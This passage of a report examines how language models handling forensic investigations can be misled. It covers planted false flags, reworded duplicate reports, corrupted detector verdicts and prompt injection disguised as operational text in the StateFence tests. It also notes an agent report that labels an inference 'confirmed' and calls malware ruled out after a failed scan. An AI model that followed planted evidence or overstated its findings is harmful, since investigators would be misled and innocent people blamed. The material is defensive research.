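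They measured confidence only for GPT-4o, using the probabilities it assigned to the words in its answers. When GPT-4o identified a group's country, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it rose to 0.38 when the prompt included examples. An investigator therefore couldn't have read GPT-4o's confidence as the chance that it was right. The measure doesn't show the direction of the gap, so it doesn't by itself prove overconfidence.

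GPT-5's result for known groups suggests that newer models can be quite good at matching attacks to groups, but the false-flag scores show that false flags, the harder problem, were still a problem in 2025. All the models in both studies are now old, so an organization should test its current model on cases with planted clues. It should score "unknown" as the right answer when the evidence isn't enough to identify the attacker.

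### Why models may favor famous groups

Models learn about hacking groups mostly from published reports, and security companies write far more about some groups than others. A model may therefore name Lazarus before a little-known group with the same habits, just as an analyst might.

Searching for reports during the investigation can strengthen this preference. Rani and Shukla (2025), in *AURA*, describe an attribution system that does so in several steps:

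1. A model picks out the techniques, tools, addresses and dates in the case.
2. The system finds passages in past reports whose meaning is similar.
3. Another model decides whether the passages are relevant, and the system searches the web if they aren't.
4. A final model chooses a group and writes a justification.

Suppose the system's library contains 60 reports that connect a tool with Lazarus and three that connect it with a smaller group. If the system retrieved ten of them at random, nine or ten would normally name Lazarus. This proportion reflects how much people have written about Lazarus, not how often each group uses the tool. Many of the 60 reports may repeat the same original finding.

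An intruder can plant a false flag by copying an indicator from a famous group. The system then retrieves reports about that group, and the final model can write a well-sourced justification for the wrong name. Old reports, such as the first advisories about Neuron, cause a similar error if nobody has linked them to later corrections.

Rani and Shukla also define the system's answer as one member of a set of known groups, so it can't be a new group or "unknown".

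Some of these problems have simple remedies, which still need testing. The harness can limit how many passages it retrieves about each group and trace repeated claims to their first source. It can replace the groups' names with letters before the model compares them, so that fame has less influence. It can also require the model to list evidence against its preferred group, because the attribution should depend on how much better the evidence fits that group than the alternatives.

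### When to name no one

Investigators should not name an attacker if an outsider could have copied all the evidence, such as code samples, file names and techniques described in public reports. They also should not name one if the evidence fits two groups about equally well, or if the only clue they have explained is a false flag, because proving that somebody framed Lazarus, for example, doesn't show who did it.

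Even experienced companies have left attacks unattributed. Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018), published five days after the attack, described code similarities that pointed to different possible culprits and raised the possibility of a false flag, but did not name an attacker.

A victim usually has too little evidence to determine who was behind an attack. NSA and NCSC warn that attribution is particularly difficult for people responding to an incident on a victim's network. The Turla finding depended on evidence from many victims. For the 2020 indictment, the U.S. Department of Justice credited help from Google, Cisco, Facebook, Twitter and several foreign governments.

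A company can nearly always remove the intruder, replace stolen passwords and repair its systems without knowing which group attacked it. Suspecting a particular group can still help, because investigators can search for its other known tools, as long as they don't limit the search to those. The report can describe how the attack resembles that group's and list the intruder as "unknown". The company can send the files, addresses and connection times to a national cybersecurity agency, which may recognize the intruder from attacks on other victims.

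## Weighing sources that disagree

Investigators often find records that contradict each other, such as a server log that shows routine maintenance and a network sensor that shows data leaving the company. An intruder with enough access can forge any number of records, so the account with more records behind it may still be false.

### Counting independent sources

Corroboration depends on the number of independent sources rather than the number of artifacts. For example, a maintenance note, a scheduled task's description and an entry in the server's log may all indicate that the backup team was at work, but they count as one source if a single stolen administrator account could have written all three.

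An investigator can count independent sources by listing the access needed to fake each artifact, then grouping the artifacts that someone could fake with the same access.

| Artifact | Access needed to fake it | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance note | Administrator rights on the server | A |
| Description of the scheduled task | Administrator rights on the server | A |
| Entry in the server's log | Administrator rights on the server | A |
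| Forwarded copy of that entry | The same rights, before the server sent the entry | A |
| Change record | An account in the ticket system | B |
| Network sensor's record of the connection | Control of the sensor | C |

The forwarded copy only repeats the server's log, so it adds no new observation. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) describes two mistakes: treating a relayed report as a new observation, which can count the same evidence twice, and treating a new observation as a relay, which can throw evidence away. An investigator would make the second mistake by dismissing the sensor's record as another copy of the server's log.

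Having a second agent read the same evidence does not add a second source. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that three agents sharing a model family, a document collection or a tool may provide much less independent information than three independent sources would.

Counting a group as one source is a cautious simplification. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, give a standard formula for sources whose errors are partly linked:

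effective number of sources = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

If k sources are equally reliable and the errors of each pair have correlation ρ, they count as k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent sources. Three sources with a correlation of 0.3 count as about 1.9, and with a correlation of 1 they count as one. Ordinary mistakes in three artifacts may be only weakly correlated, but deliberate falsification correlates the errors strongly because an intruder who fakes one artifact has a reason to make the others match.

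### A planted note in numbers

All the figures in this example are invented. An investigator has to decide whether some activity on a server was maintenance or an intrusion. In similar past cases, maintenance was four times as common, so the odds start at 4 to 1. Each new piece of evidence changes them by this rule:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence | maintenance) / P(evidence | intrusion)

The investigator finds a maintenance note. Such notes appear in 50% of maintenance cases and in 5% of intrusions, because real staff happened to leave one. The note therefore multiplies the odds of maintenance over intrusion by 10, from 4:1 to 40:1.

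That calculation assumes intruders never plant notes. Suppose instead that 40% of the intruders who would otherwise leave no note plant one. A note then appears in 5% + 0.40 × 95% = 43% of intrusions, and finding one multiplies the odds by only 50/43, or about 1.16.

The investigator next looks for a change record in a system the intruder can't reach. Such a record is missing in 10% of maintenance cases and 99% of intrusions. The investigator finds none, which multiplies the odds of maintenance against intrusion by 10/99.

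| What the investigator knows | Odds, maintenance to intrusion | Chance of maintenance |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| There is a note, and intruders never plant them | 40 to 1 | 98% |
| There is a note, and 40% of those intruders plant one | 4.7 to 1 | 82% |
| The same, and there is no change record | 0.47 to 1 | 32% |

If the change record had existed, the odds would have risen to about 420 to 1. The record can shift the odds a lot in either direction, but the note barely shifts them once planting is common. If more than about 47% of those intruders planted notes, finding a note would count slightly against maintenance.

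Nobody knows what share of intruders plant notes, but an investigator can work out how large that share would have to be to change the conclusion. If there is no change record, intrusion becomes the more likely explanation if more than about 16% of intruders plant notes.

The same arithmetic shows why the three artifacts on the server count as one source. If each multiplied the odds by 10, the odds of maintenance would be 4,000 to 1. But suppose the 40% who plant a note also write the task description and the log entry. All three then appear together in at least 38% of intrusions and at most 50% of maintenance cases, so the odds can't exceed about 5.3 to 1.

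The calculation also assumes that notes and change records are unrelated once we know which explanation is true. But staff who write notes are probably also more careful about filing change records. A note without a record would then be even less typical of maintenance, and the odds of maintenance would fall further.

### Whether models notice a shared origin

When the prompt states how closely reports depend on each other, some models can weigh them almost perfectly. Shao and colleagues gave four models 2,976 problems in which two sources each sent three reports on a yes-or-no question. Each report was correct 65% of the time, and the prompt stated how closely reports from the same source depended on each other.

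| Weight given to three agreeing reports from one source | Dependence of 0.3 | Complete dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Correct weight, in independent reports | 1.70 | 1.00 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2.64 | 2.91 |

At a dependence of 0.3, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol both gave the three reports a weight of 1.70. Haiku overcounted, treating complete duplicates almost like three separate witnesses. GPT-6 Luna undercounted at 0.3, with a weight of only 0.67.

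Telling a model to count each source once is a common remedy that can make its answers less accurate. The instruction made Haiku more accurate when the reports were completely dependent and less accurate when they were independent. Opus and Sol followed it exactly and also did worse when the reports were independent, because it made them ignore good evidence. An organization would have to test the instruction on its own model.

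A model running an investigation isn't given a figure for how much its sources depend on one another, and without one it can be much easier to mislead. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) gave models false reports about invented people and let them answer "true", "false" or "unsure". Gemini Pro answered "true" 11% of the time after one report, 59% after three identical copies, and 100% after three reports in different words. A note saying that identical reports were copies made no significant difference to two smaller models, phi4 and Llama 3.2. An intruder could exploit the effect of rewording by giving the same excuse in different words in a note, a task description and a log entry.

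Models also differ in how much their choices depend on whether sources are independent. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, tested 13 models on 500 scenarios with conflicting reports. Changing whether the reports rested on independent evidence shifted GPT-5.4's choices by 70 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.7's by 55, but GPT-6 Sol's by less than 1. GPT-6 Sol relied on the two sources' track records instead, and switched sides every time the researchers swapped them. Relying on track records would be risky after a break-in, because a server's log may have been accurate for years until the intruder took over the machine.

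The harness can do the grouping instead, by listing the artifacts that the suspected accounts could have written and showing them to the model as one item.

### When the tools themselves are wrong

A language model running an investigation often sees the verdicts of security tools rather than the raw data. *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools* (Zhang, 2026) tests what happens when some of those verdicts are false. The false verdicts contained no instructions, so they resemble planted claims.

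Four detectors examined records of network connections. Three labeled each connection as harmless or as one of five kinds of attack, and the fourth only classified it as normal or not. Zhang then replaced the output of one, two or three detectors with the same wrong label, marking attacks as harmless and harmless connections as a randomly chosen kind of attack.

A language model received each detector's verdict and stated confidence, and had to name the kind of traffic or abstain. Abstaining counted as an error. Most tests used Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. Zhang also tried the 3 and 14 billion parameter versions of Qwen2.5.

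| Who decides | One of four detectors wrong | Two wrong | Three wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 50–72% correct | 16–34% | 0–8% |
| Model alone, reasoning step by step | 69–88% | 32–42% | 2–13% |
| Model with an independent check | 100% | 89–92% | 84–88% |
| Fixed rule with the same check | 100% | 100% | 80–83% |
| Weighted vote, with the check as a fifth voter | 100% | 86–87% | 53–54% |

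With honest detectors, the models scored at least 97%. They rarely accepted a single false verdict, but it often led them to abstain, which might be enough for an intruder who only wants to delay an investigation. When Zhang raised the false detector's stated confidence from 50% to 99%, the 7-billion-parameter model's abstentions rose from 1% to 13% of connections. The 14-billion-parameter model abstained more than the smaller one, and no model adopted the wrong label more than 9% of the time in that test.

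The models struggled with disagreements between detectors even when the detectors were unaltered. On 300 connections with such disagreements, a reliability-weighted vote was right at least 99% of the time, but Llama abstained on 63%.

The models' explanations suggest that they were mostly counting tools. When they abstained on false evidence, they cited disagreement between the tools in 94% of their explanations, and when they accepted a false verdict, they cited the number of tools that agreed in 95%. An intruder who controls several tools can change how many agree.

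#### How the independent check works

Zhang's method, Conflict-Aware Evidence Verification, has four steps:

1. A program takes a vote in which every detector counts equally. It ignores their stated confidence, since a compromised tool can report any confidence it likes.
2. It measures conflict as 1 minus the share of detectors that support the leading answer. If three of four agree, the conflict is 0.25.
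3. It compares the connection's raw measurements, which the false verdicts don't affect, with known examples of each kind of traffic.
4. If the conflict is above 0.25 or the comparison doesn't support the vote, a model or a fixed rule decides between the leading answers or abstains. Otherwise the vote stands.

The comparison in the third step uses this score:

T(x, y) = distance from x to the nearest example of any other kind / distance from x to the nearest example of kind y

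A score above 1 means connection x is closer to known traffic of kind y than to anything else. On clean traffic, the method needed the language model for only 0.4% of connections.

#### What limits the result

The comparison with known examples was 100% accurate by itself in every condition. It would have been more accurate than the full method, so the experiment is better evidence for having an independent source than for this way of using one.

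The fixed rule resolved the conflict better than a language model when there were two false detectors, but the model did better when there were three. The model's advantage with three came mostly from cases where the rule abstained because the check supported neither leading answer, and only some of that advantage was statistically significant.

Extra context made the results worse. An earlier version of the method weighted the detectors by their estimated reliability and told the model which measurements had influenced one of them. With the same two detectors wrong throughout, removing the weights raised the fixed rule's accuracy from 77% to 100%, and removing the explanations raised one model's accuracy from 77% to 96%. In a pilot with three false detectors, Zhang showed the model a combined probability calculated from their verdicts. The model then followed the false majority almost every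 time, probably because the summary looked like another piece of evidence even though it came from the same corrupted tools.

The models also misread good evidence. In all 307 cases where a model using the earlier version accepted a false label, the independent check had supported the correct one, yet 88% of the explanations cited the check as support for the false label. Zhang later replaced the scores with plain statements such as "supports DoS" (a denial-of-service attack) and made the model repeat the result before deciding. Accuracy rose to 94–100%, but Zhang designed the change after studying failures in the test data and treats the improvement as a hypothesis.

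Errors in a check can carry over to the method that relies on it. Zhang mislabeled 5% to 30% of the known examples, which cut the check's accuracy to between 90% and 59%. When no more than one detector was wrong, the full method was about as inaccurate as the check and could overrule four correct detectors, while using the check as a fifth vote kept accuracy at 98% or more. When three detectors were wrong, the full method did better, scoring 52% to 81% compared with 7% to 27% for the vote.

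How an investigator should use an independent record depends on how many other sources may be false. If the investigator suspects one faulty sensor, the independent record can be given the same weight as the other sources. But an intruder with administrator rights on a machine could have altered any of its records, so in that case the investigator should rely on the independent record to decide between conflicting accounts.

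The exact percentages probably won't carry over to a current investigation, because the models were small, the traffic came from a 2017 laboratory network, and the false verdicts didn't adapt to the defense. An intruder who disguised the traffic itself would also change the measurements the check relies on.

### What to do with two records that conflict

A model may need a separate prompt to notice a conflict. *Solving versus Verifying* (2026) gave models tax cases with contradictory facts. The four most accurate models declined to answer in at most 15% of these cases, but they found 75% to 83% of the contradictions when asked to look for them. The same check also reported missing information in 80% of the sound cases, so a harness could use its reports of contradictions but not its reports of missing information.

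Once somebody has found a conflict, four rules help:

1. Keep both versions in their original form, with the place each came from.
2. Ask who could have written each one, and with what access.
3. Look for an observation that the two versions predict differently.
4. If there is no such observation, report the conflict.

Suppose a server's own log has an entry for an administrator's account logging in at the keyboard in the server room at 02:05, but the firewall, which has separate credentials, recorded a remote desktop connection to the same server in the same minute.

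A program that merges logs might drop one of these entries as a duplicate, or a model might combine them into a single login, so the original logs matter. An intruder with administrator rights could have edited the server's log but not the firewall's, so the firewall's log is more trustworthy. But both records could be true if somebody was at the keyboard when a separate connection arrived.

The investigator needs evidence that would differ between the two stories. A file changed at 02:10 fits both, so it doesn't help. A login at the keyboard means somebody was in the server room, so the door's badge reader should have recorded them. If it was working and recorded nobody that night, the server's login entry is probably false. Somebody could still have followed a colleague through the door, and the investigator should also check whether the intruder could have reached the badge system.

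If the badge records have expired, the report should state the disagreement: "The server's log records a login at the keyboard at 02:05. The firewall records a remote connection at the same time. No surviving record shows which one the account's user made." Choosing the more trustworthy record without saying so would hide evidence that somebody may have edited the log.

### Casey's certainty scale

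Investigators also need a consistent way to express how strong their evidence is. *Handling Error and Uncertainty in Forensic Computing* (Casey, 2025) presents the Certainty Scale, or C-Scale, which grades evidence largely by how hard it is to tamper with and whether independent sources agree.

| Grade | Evidence for a given explanation |
|---|---|
| C0 | Contradicts known facts |
| C1 | Highly questionable |
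| C2 | Only one source, which is not difficult to tamper with |
| C3 | Harder to tamper with, but too little for a firm conclusion, or with unexplained inconsistencies |
| C4 | Much harder to tamper with, from several independent sources that agree |
| C5 | Stronger still, with small uncertainties such as clock error or lost data |
| C6 | Tamper-proof or tamper-evident, and unquestionable |

If the examiner counts the three maintenance artifacts on the server as one source, they would be graded C2, no matter how many more the intruder added. An approved change record and a matching network record could raise the grade to C4. In the keyboard example, the unexplained conflict would keep the evidence at C3 or below.

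Examiners grade the evidence separately for each explanation. Casey's examples include a statement that a user had backdated a system on a particular day. A Windows feature called file tunneling can give new content an old file's metadata without any deliberate act by the user. An examiner who had graded the evidence under both explanations would have been less likely to state the backdating as fact. When a search finds nothing, Casey lists anti-forensics, an accident and a true absence of evidence among the explanations to consider. The UK guidance *Development of evaluative opinions* covers how forensic scientists should formulate the hypotheses they compare.

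Casey warns against confusing a grade with the probability that an explanation is true. In the planted-note example, the chance of finding a note if there was maintenance is 50%, but the chance that there was maintenance if a note is found is 82%.

There is little evidence on whether the scale improves conclusions. AlBusaidi, Mat Kiah and Abdul Waha combined it with Bayesian reasoning in *Toward a unified methodology for preliminary digital evidence assessment* and report that their method makes evaluations more transparent and limits bias, but a transparent evaluation can still be wrong. It would also be useful to know whether different examiners give the same evidence the same grade, since agreement among the examiners in Sunde and Dror's experiment was low.

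### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Intelligence agencies have promoted a different method, analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which the CIA analyst Richards Heuer developed. An analyst using ACH makes a table with explanations as columns and evidence as rows, judges the credibility of each item, and marks whether it is consistent with each explanation. The analyst then treats the explanation with the least evidence against it as the most likely.

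Planted evidence can exploit that last step. This is how an analyst might fill in the table for the server, taking the three artifacts at face value:

| Evidence | Maintenance | Intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance note | Consistent | Inconsistent |
| Description of the scheduled task | Consistent | Inconsistent |
| Entry in the server's log | Consistent | Inconsistent |
| No change record | Inconsistent | Consistent |
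| Items against the explanation | 1 | 3 |

The table favors maintenance, and each additional artifact the intruder plants strengthens that result. Marking the three artifacts as less credible would help, but the method gives no guidance on evidence from a shared source. The analyst could instead revise the second explanation to "an intrusion in which the intruder left a cover story". All three artifacts are consistent with that explanation too, leaving the missing change record as the evidence that distinguishes the two. The result therefore depends on whether the analyst thought of planted evidence before filling in the table.

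Experiments with people have mostly been discouraging. In *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 UK intelligence analysts to half a day of training in the method or to no training. The analysts then had to work out which of four fictional tribes a person belonged to, using 12 pieces of evidence and the size of each tribe.

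| | With the method | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the right tribe | 36% | 33% |
| Took the tribes' sizes into account | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Considered how well each item separated the tribes | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 that could be checked |

The method made analysts more systematic in some ways, and more of them identified all 12 items. But it also led most of them to ignore the starting odds, such as the 4 to 1 odds in favor of maintenance in the planted-note example. Only five of the 25 trained analysts followed the rule of counting only the evidence against each explanation.

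That task used evidence that was guaranteed to be accurate. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, gave 227 Canadian graduates sources of varying reliability. The group using the method still did no better than the control group on several tests of whether their probability judgments were consistent. The study had no right answers to compare the judgments with, so it didn't measure accuracy.

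The finding most relevant to planted evidence comes from an earlier experiment, Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin's *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis* (2020). As Karvetski and Mandel describe it, people using the method tended to rate two perfectly correlated clues as if they were independent, and making the overlap more obvious strengthened this tendency. An analyst who did this would count the note, the task description and the log entry as three independent pieces of evidence.

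The method doesn't reliably help language models either. In *Before the Action*, Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models to propose explanations worth testing for unfinished cases from fields including IT operations and safety investigation. Giving the models structured techniques, including this one, had mixed effects that depended on the model. The main scores came from another model comparing the proposed explanations, so they measure how useful the explanations looked, not whether they were correct.

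An investigator can still use the table to list explanations, as long as one of them is that the intruder planted evidence. Each row should then be an independent source instead of an artifact, and the investigator should ask how much more likely that source's record is under one explanation than another. Casey's scale can't replace this comparison, but it requires the investigator to consider how easily somebody could have tampered with the source.

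## Deciding whether to accept the model's report

Before anyone acts on a model's report, a person has to accept it or send it back. Current harnesses can prove that the model ran the tools it cites, but not that the records those tools read were true.

### What current harnesses enforce

Protocol SIFT is an experimental system that connects a language model to the SIFT Workstation, a free collection of more than 200 forensic tools. Its creator, Lee, explains in *Introducing Protocol SIFT* that the model chooses the tools and interprets their output, but ordinary forensic programs must produce the evidence. The system logs the model version, the prompt, the tool and its raw output at every step. If a tool fails, the model reads the error and tries other approaches until one works or it reports what is blocking it.

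Lee acknowledges that these rules reduce invented findings but don't eliminate them, and tells analysts to compare the model's summary with the raw output. This comparison would show whether the model misread a log entry, but not whether the entry itself was false.

SANS Institute, the training organization where Lee is chief AI officer, then held the Find Evil! contest from 15 April to 15 June 2026. Entrants had to turn Protocol SIFT into an agent that could investigate by itself and correct its own errors. Its announcement, *SANS Names the Five Winners of Find Evil!* (2026), reports 4,413 registrations and 291 submissions, of which 123 qualified for judging. Ninety incident responders completed 1,775 evaluations.

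SANS Institute's *The tools are free. The code is open. The excuse is gone* describes three rounds of judging. Judges first ran the entries on real case data. They then attacked the safeguards, for example by trying to make an agent alter the evidence. Finally, they reran the finalists on evidence the teams had never seen and traced findings back to raw artifacts.

| Winner | Notable safeguard | Reported result |
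|---|---|---|
| Mulder | Findings must cite logged tool calls, and a separate phase looks for counter-evidence | Found 119 of 143 artifacts of compromise in one judge's test |
| TRUDI | More than 15 checks in the server's code | Rejected false indicators in its briefing |
| Camel | The model's analysis code runs in a closed environment | Traced findings to exact scripts and commands |
| FindEvil | A code check enforces read-only access | 98.6% recall on a set of 552 attacks |
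| Protocol SIFT++ | A second agent, the Skeptic, reruns tools to refute findings | Refused all 14 destructive attempts and withdrew a false rootkit finding |

Almost all of the 123 entries blocked attempts to alter the evidence. The results in the table come from different tests, so readers can't use them to rank the winners by accuracy.

SANS is also reporting on its own event, and Lee created the baseline system, organized the contest and appears on its list of judges. Lee's prototype completed its analysis on stage in about 14 minutes. SANS estimates in one account that a person would need a day for the same analysis, and in the other a week or longer. All five winning harnesses are open source, so outsiders can repeat the tests.

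### A real record can still be false

SANS Institute considers fabrication by the model "effectively ruled out" among the judged entries. To decide whether to accept a finding, a reviewer has to separate three claims:

1. The model ran the tool it cites.
2. The tool's output supports the finding.
3. The record that the tool read is true.

According to the project's own description, *mulder*, Mulder's server checks the first claim by comparing every citation with the log of tool calls and rejecting any finding that cites a call that never happened. Another forensic agent, *witness*, uses ordinary code to check the second claim because a second model "can be talked out of a correct refutation." Neither check can establish the third claim, so a planted file can pass both.

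Real citations don't guarantee that a report's claims are correct. Mulder's developer ran three models three times each on a practice case and compared their reports with 20 facts in the published answer key. The median rate of claims that the key contradicted was 10% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 20% for both Kimi K3 and GLM-5.

Khatiwala, Addai and Xu (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Digital Forensic Evidence Discovered by Large Language Model*, attached an identifier to every row of a phone's databases so that investigators could trace each extracted item to its source. Of 42 items the model extracted, 40 were correct. But in the paper's worked example, an email address loses two letters during extraction and still receives the highest confidence score. The missing letters may be a typing error in the paper, but a correct identifier would not have prevented the model from dropping them.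 The prompt also included an instruction to correct inconsistencies in the data, which could remove signs of tampering that an investigator needs.

A second pass that tries to refute the first has a similar limit. The Skeptic in Protocol SIFT++ reran the tools and found that the harness had misread harmless data as a rootkit, which is malware that hides itself in the operating system. But if a record on the disk is false, rerunning the same tool will return the same false record.

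A refutation pass is more likely to work if it examines the evidence in a different way. Lee's example is two tools that list the programs running in a computer's memory. One reads the operating system's own list, and the other searches the memory directly. A program that only the second tool finds may have been hidden.

The contest's published rules don't require any test with falsified evidence. The call for entries, *The Speed Problem*, lists six judging criteria: autonomy, accuracy, breadth and depth, constraints on the agent, the audit trail, and usability. It also asks entrants whether they tested for "spoliation", but this means damage by the agent, not by an earlier intruder. One optional project idea was to compare a machine's disk with its memory and flag disagreements, which could expose some falsified records.

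In the closest reported test, TRUDI received a briefing that contained planted indicators, searched for them, found nothing and rejected the briefing. This is encouraging because a model could easily have repeated what it was told. However, the evidence itself was intact and contradicted the briefing. If an intruder had planted matching traces on the disk, the search would have found them. An empty search could also lead an agent to reject a true briefing if the intruder had deleted the traces.

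### How Mulder handled a suspect's cleanup

Mulder's developer used a practice case from NIST, the US standards institute, about a departing employee who copied secret project files and then tried to remove the traces. An early version of Mulder investigated the case on 20 April 2026. In 34 minutes it made 246 tool calls and produced 14 findings, labeling 13 "confirmed" and one an inference.

Mulder detected the cleanup. It found that the suspect had searched for anti-forensic tools, that the cleaning programs CCleaner and Eraser had run on the last day, and that Google Drive's synchronization program had run about eight minutes after Eraser. Its report recommended obtaining records from Google, Apple and the company's email service, which are all sensible independent sources.

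The report also contains errors that a reviewer could find without opening the disk:

- **An inference became a fact.** One finding explains that Mulder couldn't confirm whether the suspect had emailed any documents. The timeline, which is labeled "confirmed", has "final email sent" at the same minute, although the evidence shows only that Outlook ran.
- **The dates conflict.** The report dates the first theft to 15 February 2015 and blames only the "informant" account, but it also dates the creation of that account's folder to 22 March. The February time came from a link file, which stores a copy of the target file's own times, so it may not show when anyone used this computer.
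- **Routine deletion counted as cleanup.** The list of deliberately deleted files includes temporary database files that the database software normally deletes by itself.
- **File names went unquestioned.** Folders called "design" and "proposal" contained files with names such as "winter_storm.amr" and "landscape.png". The report describes such files as media, archives and diaries, without considering that somebody might have renamed project documents.

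These errors remained after the phase that looks for counter-evidence had run. Mulder listed two hypotheses as ruled out: that a second, unrelated incident had occurred, and that the computer contained malware or a remote-access tool.

The second hypothesis should have remained open. The malware scan couldn't run because the disk images didn't open in the required way, so Mulder relied on keyword searches of recovered data. If somebody had controlled the computer remotely, the employee might not have been responsible for the activity. A more accurate entry would be: "Keyword searches found no remote-access tool. The malware scan failed."

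This case tests how an agent deals with deleted and disguised files, but not whether it would detect invented evidence against an innocent employee.

### How one false item can affect several conclusions

An agent often bases several judgments on the same evidence and uses earlier judgments in later steps. If it accepts a false ticket comment, it may lower an alert's severity, describe the incident as routine, recommend waiting, and leave the attacker's domain out of its list of indicators. *StateFence* (Dai and Guerra-Manzanares, 2026) calls this evidence-chain contamination.

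Researchers tested four models on four tasks: rating an alert's severity, summarizing an incident, recommending a response and extracting indicators. Each model received 64 attacked cases per task. Some attacks used a direct order, while others disguised the order as ordinary operational text, split it across several records, or put it where it would remain available in later steps.

The StateFence defense treats each task differently. It removes suspicious instructions before the model writes a summary but preserves suspicious addresses when the task is to list them. For severity ratings, it also applies fixed rules that can override the model.

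| Model | Wrong severity: no defense / StateFence | Right on clean evidence, wrong when attacked: no defense / StateFence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 53% / 13% | 22% / 5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34% / 11% | 19% / 2% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 56% / 9% | 25% / 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27% / 5% | 25% / 6% |

The last column is the better measure of harm, because a model can rate an alert wrongly without any attack. The two columns probably cover different sets of cases, since Qwen with StateFence has more attack-induced errors than total errors.

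Most of the improvement came from the severity rules, which on their own cut Claude's error rate from 53% to 17%. Removing suspicious text without the rules raised it to 73%, probably because useful context was lost too. But the rules match specific combinations of clues in the test scenarios, such as an administrator account with logins from impossibly distant places, so the low error rates may not hold for attacks that the rules don't describe.

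Filtering can also remove evidence. When Dai and Guerra-Manzanares used the filter meant for summaries on indicator extraction, average recall across the four models fell from 89% to 59%. A harness should therefore keep the original records available even if it gives the model a filtered copy.

In a further test, the agent had to get the indicators, severity and response all correct. It succeeded in 58% of cases without a defense and 89% with StateFence. The test shows that attacked evidence can spoil several conclusions. But the model produced all three parts in a single answer, and the researchers point out that the scores don't show whether one error caused another.

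These results also mostly concern prompt injection. Even the disguised attacks were meant to steer the agent, and there is no separate score for false statements without instructions. The closest test had 12 handmade cases, including some that presented the misuse of an administrator account as harmless maintenance. GPT-5.4 got 11 right without a defense and all 12 with StateFence. Some of those cases also contained instructions, so the test doesn't measure how well the model or StateFence resists false statements alone.

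One StateFence rule requires the agent to cite at least two sources before recommending that a company isolate a machine or block an address. This rule would offer little protection against a set of planted records. The program counts different source identifiers without checking whether the sources support the action or whether one person could have written both, so a false note and a false log entry from the same server would satisfy the rule.

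### A reviewer's checklist for one finding

A reviewer who can't check every finding should start with those that name a person, dismiss suspicious activity, or would lead to action that is hard to undo. Some harnesses require a person's approval. In AppliedIR's Valhuntir, only a person with a password can approve a finding, but automation bias can still lead that person to approve it too readily.

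Suppose a model submits this invented finding:

> The investigation confirmed that J. Okafor stole the payroll database at 21:40 on 12 November by copying it to a personal USB drive, and it ruled out malware.

The model's report cites three real artifacts on Okafor's laptop: a link file for "payroll.db" on a removable drive, a login entry for Okafor's account, and a text file headed "files to take". The harness accepts the finding because every citation leads to a logged tool call.

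| Question | What the reviewer finds |
|---|---|
| Where does each fact come from? | The link file indicates that somebody opened a file on a removable drive. Nothing records a copy, shows who owns the drive or identifies the person at the keyboard. |
| Who could have written each record? | Anyone with administrator rights on the laptop could have written all three, so they count as one source. |
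| Did the model test a rival explanation? | Somebody else might have controlled the laptop. The model searched for the names of known remote-access tools, but its malware scan failed. |
| What is missing? | The laptop forwarded no program-start events between 21:00 and 22:00, and nobody has found the drive. |
| What would reverse the finding? | A remote session at 21:40 would undermine the claim about Okafor. If a complete log on the payroll server showed no access to the database, the claim of theft would be doubtful too. |

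The finding fails on all five questions. The reviewer should send it back, with a request to repeat the malware scan and obtain the payroll server's log, which Okafor's laptop account can't change. Until those results arrive, the report could read:

> A link file indicates that somebody opened "payroll.db" from a removable drive at 21:40 on 12 November, while J. Okafor's account was logged in to the laptop. Anyone with administrator rights on the laptop could have falsified these records. We do not know who was using the account or whether the file contained payroll data. The malware scan failed, and the laptop's forwarded program-start events are missing for that hour. We have requested the payroll server's log.

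If that log shows that Okafor's account exported the database to the laptop at 21:32, the reviewer can accept that the data reached the laptop. The report should still attribute the export to the account, not to Okafor. If the log shows no export that evening, the reviewer should run the usual checks on an empty search result before rejecting the claim of theft.
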